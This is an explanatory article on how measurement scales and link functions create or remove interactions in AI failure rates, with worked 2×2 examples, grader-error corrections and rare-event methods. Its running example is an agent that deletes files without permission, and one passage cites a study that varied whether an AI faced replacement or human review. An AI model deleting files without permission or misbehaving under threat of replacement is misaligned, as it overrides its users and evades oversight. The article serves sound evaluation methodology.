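# How the choice of measurement scale creates or removes interactions in AI model failure rates

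## Interactions in failure rates, and the scales on which they are measured

In statistics, two conditions interact when their joint effect on an outcome differs from the sum of their separate effects. In tests of AI models, the outcome is usually a failure rate, the share of runs in which the model breaks a rule, gets the answer wrong or otherwise fails by the tester's definition. A deadline in the prompt may raise that share a little, and so may a long, cluttered input. A much larger rise when both are present may suggest that the two conditions combine to cause failures.

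Whether two factors interact depends on both the data and the scale. The scale is the quantity the tester uses to express the outcome, such as the failure rate, its logarithm, or the odds of failing. The same results can show a large interaction on one scale, none on another, and an interaction in the opposite direction on a third.

Statisticians have long known that interactions depend on the scale of measurement. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, a review that draws mostly on epidemiology, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) define interaction as a failure of separate effects to combine additively. When the outcome has two values, such as survival and death or pass and fail, they look for additivity in "some function of the probability", which the analyst has to choose. They slightly regret the word "interaction", because a statistical interaction does not imply that the two factors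 act on each other physically or biologically.

### A test with two conditions

The smallest design that can show an interaction is the 2×2 factorial test. The experimenter runs the model under all four combinations of two conditions, A and B, each either off or on. Each combination is a cell with its own failure rate: p00 with both conditions off, p10 with only A on, p01 with only B on, and p11 with both on. An experimenter who tests A and B only separately never observes p11, and so cannot detect an interaction on any scale.

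Suppose an AI agent is told not to delete files without asking. Condition A is a deadline in the prompt, condition B is a long, irrelevant log file, and a failure is a deletion without permission. The tester has run all four combinations (neither condition, A alone, B alone, and both) enough times that sampling error is negligible.

| Failure rate | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 1% | 5% |
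| A on | 5% | 21.5% |

In this table, condition A raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points when B is off, from 1% to 5%, and by 16.5 points when B is on, from 5% to 21.5%. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review of the same design in medicine, distinguishes these separate effects from the main effect of A, which is their average. Here the average is 10.25 points, which matches neither effect. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 16.5 − 4 = 12.5 points. Comparing the effects of B with A on and off gives the same result.

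The general definition replaces each failure rate p with g(p), where g is the chosen scale:

interaction = [g(p11) − g(p01)] − [g(p10) − g(p00)] = g(p11) − g(p10) − g(p01) + g(p00)

If the result is zero, the conditions are additive on that scale. Setting it to zero gives a prediction for the joint cell, g(p11) = g(p10) + g(p01) − g(p00). This prediction is often easier to interpret than the interaction because it can be converted back into a failure rate from any scale.

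*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) contains a small real example of an interaction. On a set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's language models lost five of 300 answers (1.67%) to one kind of execution failure, and raising the limit on output length eliminated all five failures. On a second benchmark, ARC, there were no such failures under either limit. The interaction between task and output limit is therefore (0 − 1.67) − (0 − 0) = −1.67 percentage points.

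Many audits use a looser rule and report a combination as special when it does worse than either condition alone. The agent's 21.5% passes that test, since each condition alone gives 5%. But a joint rate of 9% would also pass, even though it is just the 1% baseline plus 4 points for each condition. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how many false flags this rule can produce. They built 150 synthetic datasets from language models' questionnaire answers about fictional Indian personas, keeping the effect of each identity attribute and removing every interaction. The looser rule, paired with a test that shuffles the identity labels, still flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups per dataset. Comparing each subgroup with the additive prediction, using a test built for that purpose, cut the false flags to 0.09 per dataset. Their prediction is additive on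 the scale of the questionnaire answers, and they present it as a working definition.

### Four scales for a failure rate

The failure-rate scale, g(p) = p, has the advantage that differences on it convert directly to numbers of failures. An interaction of 12.5 percentage points means 125 more failures per thousand runs than the tester would expect from the separate effects.

On the log scale, g(p) = ln p, adding effects means multiplying failure rates. This scale suits a tester who thinks of a condition as making failure "five times as likely", whatever the starting rate.

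The log success rate, g(p) = ln(1 − p), suits conditions that cause failures independently. A run then passes only if it avoids every cause of failure, and the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

Log-odds, g(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), treat failure and success alike (swapping the two only changes the sign) and never yield a predicted rate below 0% or above 100%. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a further reason to use them. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is a far larger relative change. In log-odds, the steps from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% are all about the same size, since each roughly doubles the odds.

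Neither log-odds nor the log failure rate has a finite value for a cell without failures, because zero has no logarithm. Three of the four cells in the DeepSeek comparison had no failures.

Choosing one of these scales as the one on which effects add means choosing a link function, which converts the failure rate into a value on that scale. The inverse of the link converts that value back into a failure rate. Some models also expose the probabilities they assign to each next token (a word or piece of a word), so a tester can use token log-probability, or the margin between an acceptable answer and its best competitor, instead of a count of failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions such as "do not say Paris", used such probabilities and found that the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely in 27.2% of failures and also in 12.8% of successes, which a pass-or-fail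 score would not have distinguished from the other successes.

### The same four cells on each scale

The table below shows the file-deletion example on all four scales. The last column gives the joint failure rate that additivity on each scale would predict, compared with the observed 21.5%.

| Scale | Both off | A only, or B only | Both on | Interaction | Predicted joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
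| Failure rate | 1% | 5% | 21.5% | +12.5 points | 9% |
| Log failure rate | −4.605 | −2.996 | −1.537 | −0.15 | 25% |
| Log success rate | −0.010 | −0.051 | −0.242 | −0.15 | 8.8% |
| Log-odds | −4.595 | −2.944 | −1.295 | 0.00 | 21.5% |

On the failure-rate scale, each condition alone adds 4 percentage points to a baseline of 1%, so the predicted rate with both is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9%. The observed rate is 12.5 points higher than predicted. A tester working in percentages would report that the deadline and the log file strongly reinforce each other.

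On the log scale, the same rates give a negative interaction. Each condition alone multiplies the failure rate by five, so without an interaction both together would give 1% × 5 × 5 = 25%. The observed rate of 21.5% is 0.86 times that, so the interaction is ln 0.86 = −0.15. A tester using risk ratios would report that the conditions partly weaken each other's effects.

The log success rate is based on the share of runs that pass. With both conditions off, 99% pass. Either condition alone lowers this to 95%, so 95/99, or 0.9596, of the runs that would have passed still do. If the two conditions acted independently, the pass rate with both on would be 0.99 × 0.9596 × 0.9596 = 0.912, and 8.8% of runs would fail. The actual pass rate is 78.5%. The ratio 0.785/0.912 is 0.861, and its logarithm is −0.15, the same as the interaction in log failure rate. But a negative interaction in log success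 rate means more failures than expected, while a negative interaction in log failure rate means fewer.

In log-odds the interaction disappears. The odds of failure are 1 to 99 (0.0101) with both conditions off and 5 to 95 (0.0526) with either one on, so each condition multiplies the odds by 5.21. Both together should give odds of 0.0101 × 5.21 × 5.21 = 0.274, which is a failure rate of 0.274/1.274 = 21.5%. A tester who fits a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, would report that the conditions do not interact. The 12.5-point interaction is called removable because a change of scale eliminates it.

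Addition and independent survival predict nearly the same joint failure rate here, 9% and 8.8%, but only because the separate rates are low. If each condition alone made half of all runs fail, addition would predict a joint rate of 99% and independent survival about 75%.

None of the four calculations contains an error, and collecting more data would only make each result more precise. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Issues With Interactions*, make the same point with a simulated study of a mentoring programme meant to stop employees from quitting. The programme cut quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The reduction was larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers in relative terms (76% against 30%) and in log-odds. These results are consistent because they describe the same quitting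 rates in different units.

### Why a claim about combined conditions needs a scale

Two conditions that each affect the failure rate by themselves cannot be additive on both the failure rate and its log. If they are additive on the failure rate, then p11 = p10 + p01 − p00. To be additive on the log failure rate as well, they must also satisfy p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Substituting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives (p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) = 0, which holds only if at least one condition has no effect by itself. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) notes that two factors that both affect the outcome always interact on some scale, so reporting an interaction without naming the scale adds little to reporting that both factors matter.

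Their main example shows the same pattern as the file-deletion one. In a study of lung cancer, the risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% for exposed non-smokers, 0.95% for unexposed smokers and 4.50% for exposed smokers. The interaction is +2.99 percentage points on the risk scale, but the joint risk is only 0.78 times what multiplying the separate risk ratios predicts. Berrington de González and Cox discuss another study of the two hazards, in which smokers exposed to asbestos had 43.1 times the baseline risk. Addition predicts 30.9 times and multiplication 221.3 times. The excess over 30.9 was not statistically significant, so an analyst could report either that the hazards add up or that they interact negatively on the multiplicative scale.

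AI testers face the same choice of scale. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of test scenarios, such as whether the AI faced replacement and whether humans would review its actions, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models. Their main analysis assumes that the effects add in log-odds. In a brief exploratory check, they tested one feature, whether misbehaviour would achieve its aim, for interactions with three others and found none that were significant. This is weak evidence that interactions are absent in log-odds, and even effects that add in log-odds may not add in percentage points. The file-deletion agent has no interaction in log-odds, but adding its separate effects in percentage points predicts a failure rate of 9%, when the actual rate is 21.5%.

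Changing the scale sometimes makes little difference. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) tested how output format, an assigned persona and urgent wording affect the share of 164 programming problems that a model solves. They measured interactions only on the raw pass rate, and reported "super-additive degradation" in two OpenAI models. The largest gap was for GPT-4o-mini when the prompt required JSON (a structured text format), assigned an expert persona and used moderately urgent wording. Adding the separate effects predicts a pass rate of 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2%. Redoing the prediction in log-odds from the published figures gives 84.8%, which reduces the shortfall only from 12.2 to 11.6 percentage points.

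The choice of scale does not settle whether "degradation" is the right word in this case. GPT-4o-mini solved 120 problems with all three constraints, against 121 with none. The prediction was so high because the JSON format and the urgent wording each raised the pass rate when used alone.

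## How a nonlinear scale turns separate effects into an interaction

The 12.5-point interaction in the file-deletion example disappears in log-odds because it comes entirely from the curve that converts log-odds into failure rates. The curve is S-shaped, so a fixed step in log-odds changes the failure rate a lot in the middle and very little at either end. A condition that moves the model along the curve therefore changes every other condition's effect in percentage points.

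*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) illustrates this with a house purchase. Liking the house and expecting a profit from it can each add a fixed sum to what a buyer will pay, with no interaction. But the effect of expected profit on the probability of buying depends on how much the buyer likes the house. Someone who loves the house will almost certainly buy it, so a slightly higher expected profit barely changes that probability, while the same increase could persuade a lukewarm buyer.

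### Deriving the interaction

Suppose that two conditions with strengths x1 and x2 add in log-odds:

p = σ(η), where η = b + β1x1 + β2x2

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^−η), which turns log-odds into a failure rate. The baseline b is the log-odds of failure with both conditions off, and β1 and β2 are the effects of the conditions.

The slope of σ at any point is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50% and about 0.01 at a failure rate of 1%, so the same small push in log-odds moves the rate 25 times as far in the first case. The effect of condition 1 on the failure rate is its effect in log-odds times this slope:

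∂p/∂x1 = β1 p(1 − p)

Condition 2 enters this expression only through p. To see how it changes the effect of condition 1, differentiate again, this time with respect to x2. The derivative of p(1 − p) with respect to p is 1 − 2p, and p itself changes with x2 at the rate β2 p(1 − p). Multiplying these together gives the cross-derivative:

∂²p/∂x1∂x2 = β1β2 p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

This is the interaction in failure rates for very small changes in the two conditions. If both conditions raise the failure rate, the interaction is positive when that rate is below 50%, zero at 50% and negative above 50%. It is largest in magnitude at failure rates of about 21% and 79%. If one condition raises the failure rate and the other lowers it, β1β2 is negative and the signs swap.

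Conditions that are either on or off cause larger jumps, but the same pattern holds. In the table below, each condition adds 2 to the log-odds, and only the baseline differs between rows.

| Baseline log-odds | Both off | A only, or B only | Both on | Interaction in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | +24 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% | −24 points |

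The interaction is zero in the middle row because the log-odds of the four cells are symmetric around zero. For any two conditions that both raise the failure rate, the interaction is positive when b + (β1 + β2)/2 is below zero and negative when it is above zero.

Suppose the three rows are three AI models of decreasing reliability. A tester working in percentage points would report that the conditions reinforce each other in the most reliable model, add up in the next and partly cancel in the least reliable. But all three models respond to the conditions identically in log-odds. Testing a single model on three increasingly hard sets of tasks could produce the same three reports, because harder tasks raise the baseline failure rate.

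### The same problem in reverse

A model might fail 1% of the time with both conditions off, 11% with either one alone and 21% with both on. Each condition then adds 10 percentage points whether or not the other is on, so there is no interaction in failure rates.

In log-odds, the four cells are −4.60, −2.09, −2.09 and −1.32, and the interaction is −1.32 + 2.09 + 2.09 − 4.60 = −1.74. Condition A multiplies the odds of failure by 12.2 when B is off and by 2.2 when B is on. A tester using logistic regression would conclude that B removes most of A's effect. If the effects were additive in log-odds, the failure rate with both conditions on would be 60%.

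Simonsohn calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes from the curvature of the model and "conceptual" if the variables influence each other, and treats the interaction coefficient in a logistic regression as a measure of the conceptual part. That works if the effects add in log-odds. But if each condition causes failures on a different tenth of the tasks, the failure rates are 1%, 11%, 11% and 21%, and the coefficient of −1.74 is the mechanical interaction. Rohrer and Arslan object that the coefficient measures a conceptual interaction only if a hidden continuous quantity drives the outcome through a logistic curve, an assumption that researchers rarely state.

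### What other links assume

Any nonlinear link has this effect. If p = h(η), the cross-derivative is β1β2 times the second derivative of h, so the shape of h determines the sign and size of the interaction in failure rates. Each link also suits a different account of how failures happen.

The logit (log-odds) and probit links both suit a threshold model of failure. Suppose each run's tendency to fail is the sum of a fixed part, which the conditions raise or lower, and a random part, which varies from run to run. The run fails when this total passes a threshold. If the random part follows a normal distribution, the conditions' effects add on the probit scale, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. If it follows the logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, they add in log-odds. The two curves are similar at moderate failure rates but differ when failures are rare. In the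 file-deletion example, additivity on the probit scale predicts a joint rate of 16.8%, so the observed 21.5% would be a positive interaction in a probit model but no interaction in a logistic one.

The log link suits a failure that needs several steps, such as an agent choosing deletion and then skipping the confirmation step. If the deadline multiplies the chance of the first step and the log file multiplies the chance of the second, their effects on the failure rate multiply. The log success rate suits a failure that any one of several independent causes can produce. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* argues that only this scale follows from the rules of probability, because the chances of avoiding independent causes multiply and the chances of suffering them do not. The argument is sound when each cause is sufficient on its own, but it does not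 cover failures that need several steps.

Simple formulas show how far these two accounts are from plain addition:

- Independent causes: interaction in rates = −(p10 − p00)(p01 − p00)/(1 − p00)
- Multiplying rates: interaction in rates = +(p10 − p00)(p01 − p00)/p00

When failures are rare, the first interaction is roughly the product of two small numbers, which is why assuming independent causes gave nearly the same prediction as plain addition for the file-deletion agent. The second interaction is that product divided by the small baseline rate, so it can be large.

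The complementary log-log link, ln(−ln(1 − p)), suits runs with many opportunities to fail. If a run contains an average of λ random slips and a single slip is enough to fail it, the failure rate is 1 − e^−λ. Conditions that multiply λ have additive effects on the complementary log-log scale. For example, doubling the length of a task doubles λ if slips occur at a steady rate. When effects add on this scale, the interaction in failure rates changes sign at 63%, not 50%. If each condition instead contributes its own slips to λ, the causes are independent and their effects add in the log success rate.

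*Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* shows how much the choice of scale matters, using real data on vehicle searches. The search rates were about 2.0% for non-Black women, 3.8% for non-Black men and 7.3% for Black women. The table gives the predicted search rate for Black men on each scale if race and sex do not interact. The table's predictions for the log success rate and the complementary log-log come from applying those links to the same three rates.

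| Link | How failures arise if effects add on this scale | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Log success rate | Any one of several independent causes is enough | 9.0% |
| Failure rate | Each condition breaks its own separate set of runs | 9.2% |
| Probit | A tendency with normal variation passes a threshold | 12.2% |
| Logit | A tendency with logistic variation passes a threshold | 13.6% |
| Complementary log-log | Conditions multiply the number of slips, and one is enough | 13.9% |
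| Log | Several steps must occur, and each condition multiplies the chance of a different one | 14.2% |

The actual rate was 15.6%. The interaction is positive under every link here, but the excess ranges from 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points depending on the link.

### Does a logistic model need a product term?

To allow for an interaction, an analyst usually adds a product term to the logistic model:

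log-odds = b + β1x1 + β2x2 + β12x1x2

When each condition is either on or off, the last term contributes only when both are on, and β12 equals the interaction in log-odds. Social scientists have argued for two decades about how this coefficient relates to interactions in probabilities.

Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, warned that the product term's coefficient does not give the size of the interaction in probabilities and can have the opposite sign, and that standard software did not test the right quantity. In Simonsohn's example, the log-odds are x1 + x2 + 0.25x1x2, so the product term is positive. But switching x1 from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 17 percentage points when x2 is 1 and by only 9 when x2 is 2, because the probability is then already close to its upper limit. Ai and Norton recommend calculating the interaction in probabilities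 for every observation and reporting the average. As Simonsohn recounts, the econometrician William Greene objected in 2010 that this average can mean very little. In the same example, an interaction of +11 points at low values of x2 and one of −8 points at high values average out to +1.5.

Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey (2010) argued in *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models* that a significant product term is neither necessary nor sufficient for a meaningful interaction in probabilities. Political scientists often expect an interaction because of compression, the shrinking of all effects as a probability nears 0 or 1. A logistic model already includes compression, so on this view an analyst who expects no other source of interaction can omit the product term and read the interaction from the predicted probabilities.

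*Compression and Conditional Effects* (Rainey, 2015) argues that a model without a product term is biased towards finding an interaction. If both variables have nonzero coefficients, the cross-derivative of the probability is nonzero almost everywhere, so the model implies an interaction in probabilities whatever the data show when the two variables occur together. An online appendix gives an example with 39,996 yearly observations of pairs of countries. In the model without a product term, democracy and distance each lower the odds of conflict. Because conflict is also rare, the model is guaranteed to estimate a smaller effect of distance on the probability of conflict among more democratic pairs. When Rainey added the product term, its coefficient was 0.004 with a standard error of 0.004.

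The appendix also describes a simulation in which the true probability was 0.04 + 0.04X − 0.02Z, with no interaction in probabilities. The logistic model without a product term estimated one anyway. Including the term removed nearly all of the bias, except in samples of around 100,000. Including the term also makes real interactions harder to detect. In separate simulations, this loss of power was severe when the true interaction was only 2 percentage points, especially with about 1,000 observations, and slight for larger interactions and samples. Romero (2014), in *Where do Moderation Terms Come from*, similarly recommends starting with the product term and dropping it only if a likelihood-ratio test supports doing so.

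Rainey's argument is stronger when the question is whether the data show an interaction, because a model that implies an interaction whatever the data cannot test for one. But Berry and his co-authors are right that the interaction in probabilities can be real when β12 is zero, as it is in the file-deletion example. Their later paper, *Bias and Overconfidence in Parametric Models of Interactive Processes* (2015), found a wider problem. When theory does not dictate the form of the curve, many models, including logit and probit, give 95% confidence intervals for the interaction that are far too narrow.

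This difficulty mostly disappears in a 2×2 test of an AI model, because a logistic model with a product term has four parameters for four cells and so reproduces the four observed failure rates exactly. The tester can calculate the interaction in percentage points from those rates and the interaction in log-odds from β12, without either one biasing the other. The product term matters more when a condition such as input length has many levels, because the tester relies on the curve to estimate failure rates between the tested levels.

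In 2018 the editors of the *American Sociological Review* told contributors that "the case is closed" and that they should not draw conclusions about interactions from the coefficient. *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities* rejects that blanket rule. The coefficient is a valid answer to a question about log-odds, and the rule makes sense only for authors making claims about probabilities.

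### How often the wrong link produces an interaction

In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (2022), Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues measured how often analysts would report an interaction that is absent from the process generating the data. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes from two unrelated predictors whose effects add in log-odds, so the true product term was always zero. They fitted a logistic model and a linear model, which assumes that effects add in probability. For each setting, they created 10,000 datasets, each with 250 to 1,000 observations. A sound test at the usual threshold should falsely detect an interaction in 5% of these datasets.

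The logistic model's false-positive rate stayed at 5% throughout. The linear model's did so when the outcome was balanced around 50%. When both effects were 1 in log-odds and the outcome occurred more than 75% of the time, the linear model's rate was too high at every sample size. By symmetry, the same holds for outcomes that occur less than 25% of the time, where many failure rates in AI tests lie. With weaker effects of 0.25 and 0.75, the rate was less inflated in the smaller samples. Larger samples increased the false-positive rate because the linear model estimated its spurious interaction more precisely. Robust standard errors, a common fix for misspecified models, do not help because the estimate itself is wrong.

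A series expansion gives the same result as the cross-derivative. Domingue and colleagues expand the logistic function around zero and find a product term with a coefficient of about −β0β1β2/8, where β0 is the baseline log-odds. A linear model estimates this term as an interaction even though no one put an interaction into the data.

In a 2×2 test, the false-positive rate can rise quickly with more runs. The two conditions in the earlier table add exactly in log-odds. At the baseline of −3, by the usual normal approximation, a tester checking for an interaction in failure rates would find a significant one about 33% of the time with 25 runs per cell, 86% with 100 and more than 99% with 250. At a baseline of −2, that rate would stay near 5%.

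These results are false positives only if they are read as evidence that one condition changes the model's underlying sensitivity to the other. The 24-point interaction in failure rates is real, and anyone predicting the number of failures needs to include it. The simulations also assume that the true effects are additive in log-odds, which makes the logistic model correct by construction. If the true failure rates were instead 1%, 11%, 11% and 21%, the effects would be additive in percentage points. With 1,000 runs per cell, a logistic model would then find a significant interaction nearly every time, while the linear model would find one about 5% of the time.

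Linear and logistic models have also given different results in published research. Domingue and colleagues cite a study of depression in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Coleman and co-authors found a significant interaction between genetic risk and trauma with a linear model, but none with a logistic model. Genetic risk had the same effect on the log-odds of depression with and without trauma.

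The same issue arises when a tester records the number of rule violations per transcript instead of a pass or fail. If each condition multiplies the expected count, as the standard Poisson model assumes, a linear model will find an interaction that grows with the size of the separate effects. In simulations by Domingue and colleagues, the linear model for counts gave too many false positives even when one predictor had no effect. These false positives arose instead because counts vary more when their average is higher, which made the model underestimate its standard errors.

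For failure rates and counts, an analyst can choose among well-known link functions. Scores on a rating scale are harder to model because analysts may not know whether the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 8 to 9. When Domingue and colleagues stretched the upper end of a continuous scale without changing the order of the scores, the linear model again produced interactions that were not in the original data. They suggest ordinal models, which use only the order of the scores, but know of no general way to detect or correct the distortion.

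## Floors and ceilings

The logistic curve compresses differences gradually as a failure rate approaches 0% or 100%. With other limits, a real difference between two cells stops appearing in the results at all past a certain point. The range of the failure rate, the design of the test and the number of runs can each set such a limit.

### The range of the failure rate

A failure rate must lie between 0% and 100%, but adding effects in percentage points can predict a value outside that range. If 10% of runs fail with both conditions off and 60% fail with only one on, the additive prediction for both on is 110%. Even if every run fails with both on, the interaction is −10 points.

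At the bottom of the range, the interaction's sign flips. Two safeguards that each cut the failure rate from 5% to 1% would together have to bring it to −3% to show no interaction in percentage points. If they eliminate every failure, the interaction is still +3 points, and a tester might wrongly report that the safeguards interfere with each other. Log-odds avoid this problem.

A cell with a rate near 0% or 100% also leaves little room for an effect in that direction. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) compared two answer formats for getting models to reject flawed engineering designs. The models rejected 79 of 80 with one format and all 80 with the other. The researchers had decided beforehand to count only a gain of at least 20 percentage points, which was impossible from a baseline of 98.75%.

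### Limits set by the test

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about a quarter of the answers right by guessing, so failure rates level off near 75%. Suppose the share of questions a model does not know is 20% with both conditions off, 50% with either one on and 80% with both on. These shares are additive in log-odds. After guessing, the measured failure rates are 15%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 60%, and their interaction in log-odds is −0.31. Guessing does not change the interaction in the log failure rate, because it lowers the log by the same amount in every cell.

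Scores based on agreement have a chance level too. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured how closely an agent's sequence of tool calls in one language matched its sequence in another. Unrelated sequences scored about 0.56, and up to 0.95 when they were short. Correcting for this floor reversed the ranking of two smaller models on consistency across languages.

Graders set both a floor and a ceiling. If a grader catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good runs, then, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, a true failure rate p produces this measured rate:

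measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The measured failure rate cannot fall below f, the share of good runs the grader wrongly flags, or rise above s, the share of failures it catches. Consider an agent whose true failure rates are 0.01% with both conditions off, 0.5% with either one on and 20% with both on. These rates are additive in log-odds, apart from rounding. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs would report 1.01%, 1.45%, 1.45% and 18.8%. Each condition alone makes failure 50 times as likely, but the measured rate rises by only about 43%. The interaction in log-odds goes from zero to +2.4, and more runs would not reduce it.

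If the same grader's error rates are equal in every cell, it only multiplies the interaction in percentage points by s − f, which here shrinks it from 19.0 to 16.9 points. If a long log file also makes the grader less accurate, its errors can create an interaction on this scale as well.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity s and false-positive rate f from human-checked examples can estimate the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(s − f). But this correction does not help when a weak grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge caught only about a fifth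 of the failure patterns in a deployed agent's conversations. A 0% rate from such a judge sets no upper limit on the true rate unless someone collects independent human labels.

Rating scales cause a similar problem. Rohrer and Arslan simulated a predictor that had the same effect in two groups, then capped the outcome. The group nearer the cap now showed a weaker effect, so they found an interaction with ordinary regression. The interaction disappeared when they used a censored model, which treats a top score as "this value or higher".

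*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 model configurations on matched mathematics problems in 15 languages. Larger models had a smaller gap between languages with plentiful and scarce online text, an interaction of −0.265 in log-odds per standard deviation of each variable. A ceiling could have inflated this estimate, because a quarter of the combinations of model and language had accuracy above 90%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 20 configurations that scored below 90% in English, the interaction shrank to −0.188 but remained significant. They attribute a quarter to a third of the original estimate to the ceiling. This is plausible but uncertain, because the restriction also removed the strongest models, which may differ in other ways.

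### Limits set by the number of runs

Even with a perfect grader, 200 runs cannot produce a measured failure rate between 0% and 0.5%. The same agent has true failure rates of 0.01% at baseline, 0.5% under each condition alone and 20% under both. If it is run 200 times per cell, the tester should expect about one failure in each single-condition cell, but each of those cells has a 37% chance of showing none. The baseline cell has a 98% chance of showing none, so all three show no failures in 0.98 × 0.37 × 0.37 = 13% of such tests.

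The tester then sees 0, 0, 0 and about 40 failures. This looks like a pure conjunction, in which failure requires both conditions. In percentage points the error is small, because the interaction appears to be 20 points and is really 19. In log-odds the true interaction is zero, but the tester sees an apparent conjunction. Three exactly equal cells are also a borderline case for whether a change of scale can remove an interaction.

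The rule of three estimates how high the true rate could be when a cell has no events. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety specialists, states that after no events in n patients, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. For 0 events in 200, the limit is 1.5%.

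If the two single-condition cells share the same failure rate, the tester can pool them, and 0 failures in 400 gives an upper limit of 0.75%. If the shared rate were at that limit and the baseline were 0.01%, additivity in log-odds would predict a joint rate of 36%, so an observed 20% would be a negative interaction. The same four counts are therefore compatible with a positive interaction, no interaction or a negative interaction on the log-odds scale.

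The zeros are still some evidence for a conjunction. If the true failure rate were 0.01% in all three cells, all three would show no failures 94% of the time, about seven times as often as under the additive rates. More runs would settle the question, because with 1,000 per cell, the additive rates would produce zeros in all three cells less than once in 20,000 tests.

When failures are rarer, even much larger tests can record none. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on a benchmark of 520 prompts. A result with no failures is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely distinguishes them, and a condition that doubled the harm rate could easily go unnoticed. Readers cannot calculate a limit on the failure rate without the number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic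 AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a published 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer does not say how it rounds.

### Filling in the empty cells

In log-odds, a cell with no failures is at minus infinity, and a cell in which every run fails is at plus infinity. Fitting a logistic regression means finding the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. When a cell has no failures, lowering its log-odds always makes the data slightly more probable, so there is no finite best estimate. Statisticians call this problem separation.

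Software does not always warn users when a logistic model's estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted such a model to basketball results in which one team lost all 17 of its games. A standard program estimated that team's strength as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers showed no significant difference from a team that had won 13 of its 17 games.

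With three empty cells, the interaction is undefined rather than infinite, because the formula gives −1.39 + ∞ + ∞ − ∞. Any correction has to replace the infinities with finite numbers, and those numbers largely determine the result.

The simplest correction adds half a failure and half a pass to every cell. Firth's penalised regression instead adds a term to the fitting criterion that pulls the estimated rates towards 50%. Beiser-McGrath (2020) notes in *Separation and Rare Events* that with one yes-or-no condition, this amounts to adding 0.5 to each count. The same is true of a 2×2 test with a product term. The penalty's strength can be adjusted, and Kosmidis and Firth mention a proposal to use 0.1 instead of 0.5 when predicting rare events. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) describes another option, adding imaginary runs that fail at the overall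 observed rate.

A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each coefficient is before seeing the data. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) recommends a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with heavy tails, centred on zero with a scale of 2.5. This prior treats effects larger than 5 in log-odds as unlikely. The paper codes each condition as −½ or +½, so the product of two conditions is ±¼, and the same prior restricts interactions more tightly than separate effects.

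The table applies these corrections to identical data: no failures in 200 runs for three cells and 40 in 200 for the fourth.

| Correction | Interaction in log-odds | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Default Cauchy prior (most probable value) | +1.6 | 5 |
| Add 1 failure and 1 pass per cell | +3.9 | 51 |
| Add 0.5 of each, or Firth's regression | +4.6 | 101 |
| Firth's regression with a penalty of 0.1 | +6.2 | 501 |
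| Add one run per cell, failing at the overall rate of 5% | +6.9 | 1,000 |

If the data come from the additive rates, the true interaction is zero. The Cauchy prior then gives the closest estimate, but only because it gives large interactions low probability. If the true rate were 0.01% in all three empty cells, the true interaction would be +7.8, and the Cauchy prior would give the least accurate estimate.

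Adding 0.5 also makes the estimate depend on the number of runs. If the three cells still have no failures and the fourth stays at 20%, the interaction is +3.3 with 50 runs per cell, +4.6 with 200 and +6.9 with 2,000. A tester comparing two models with different numbers of runs could mistake this for a difference between the models.

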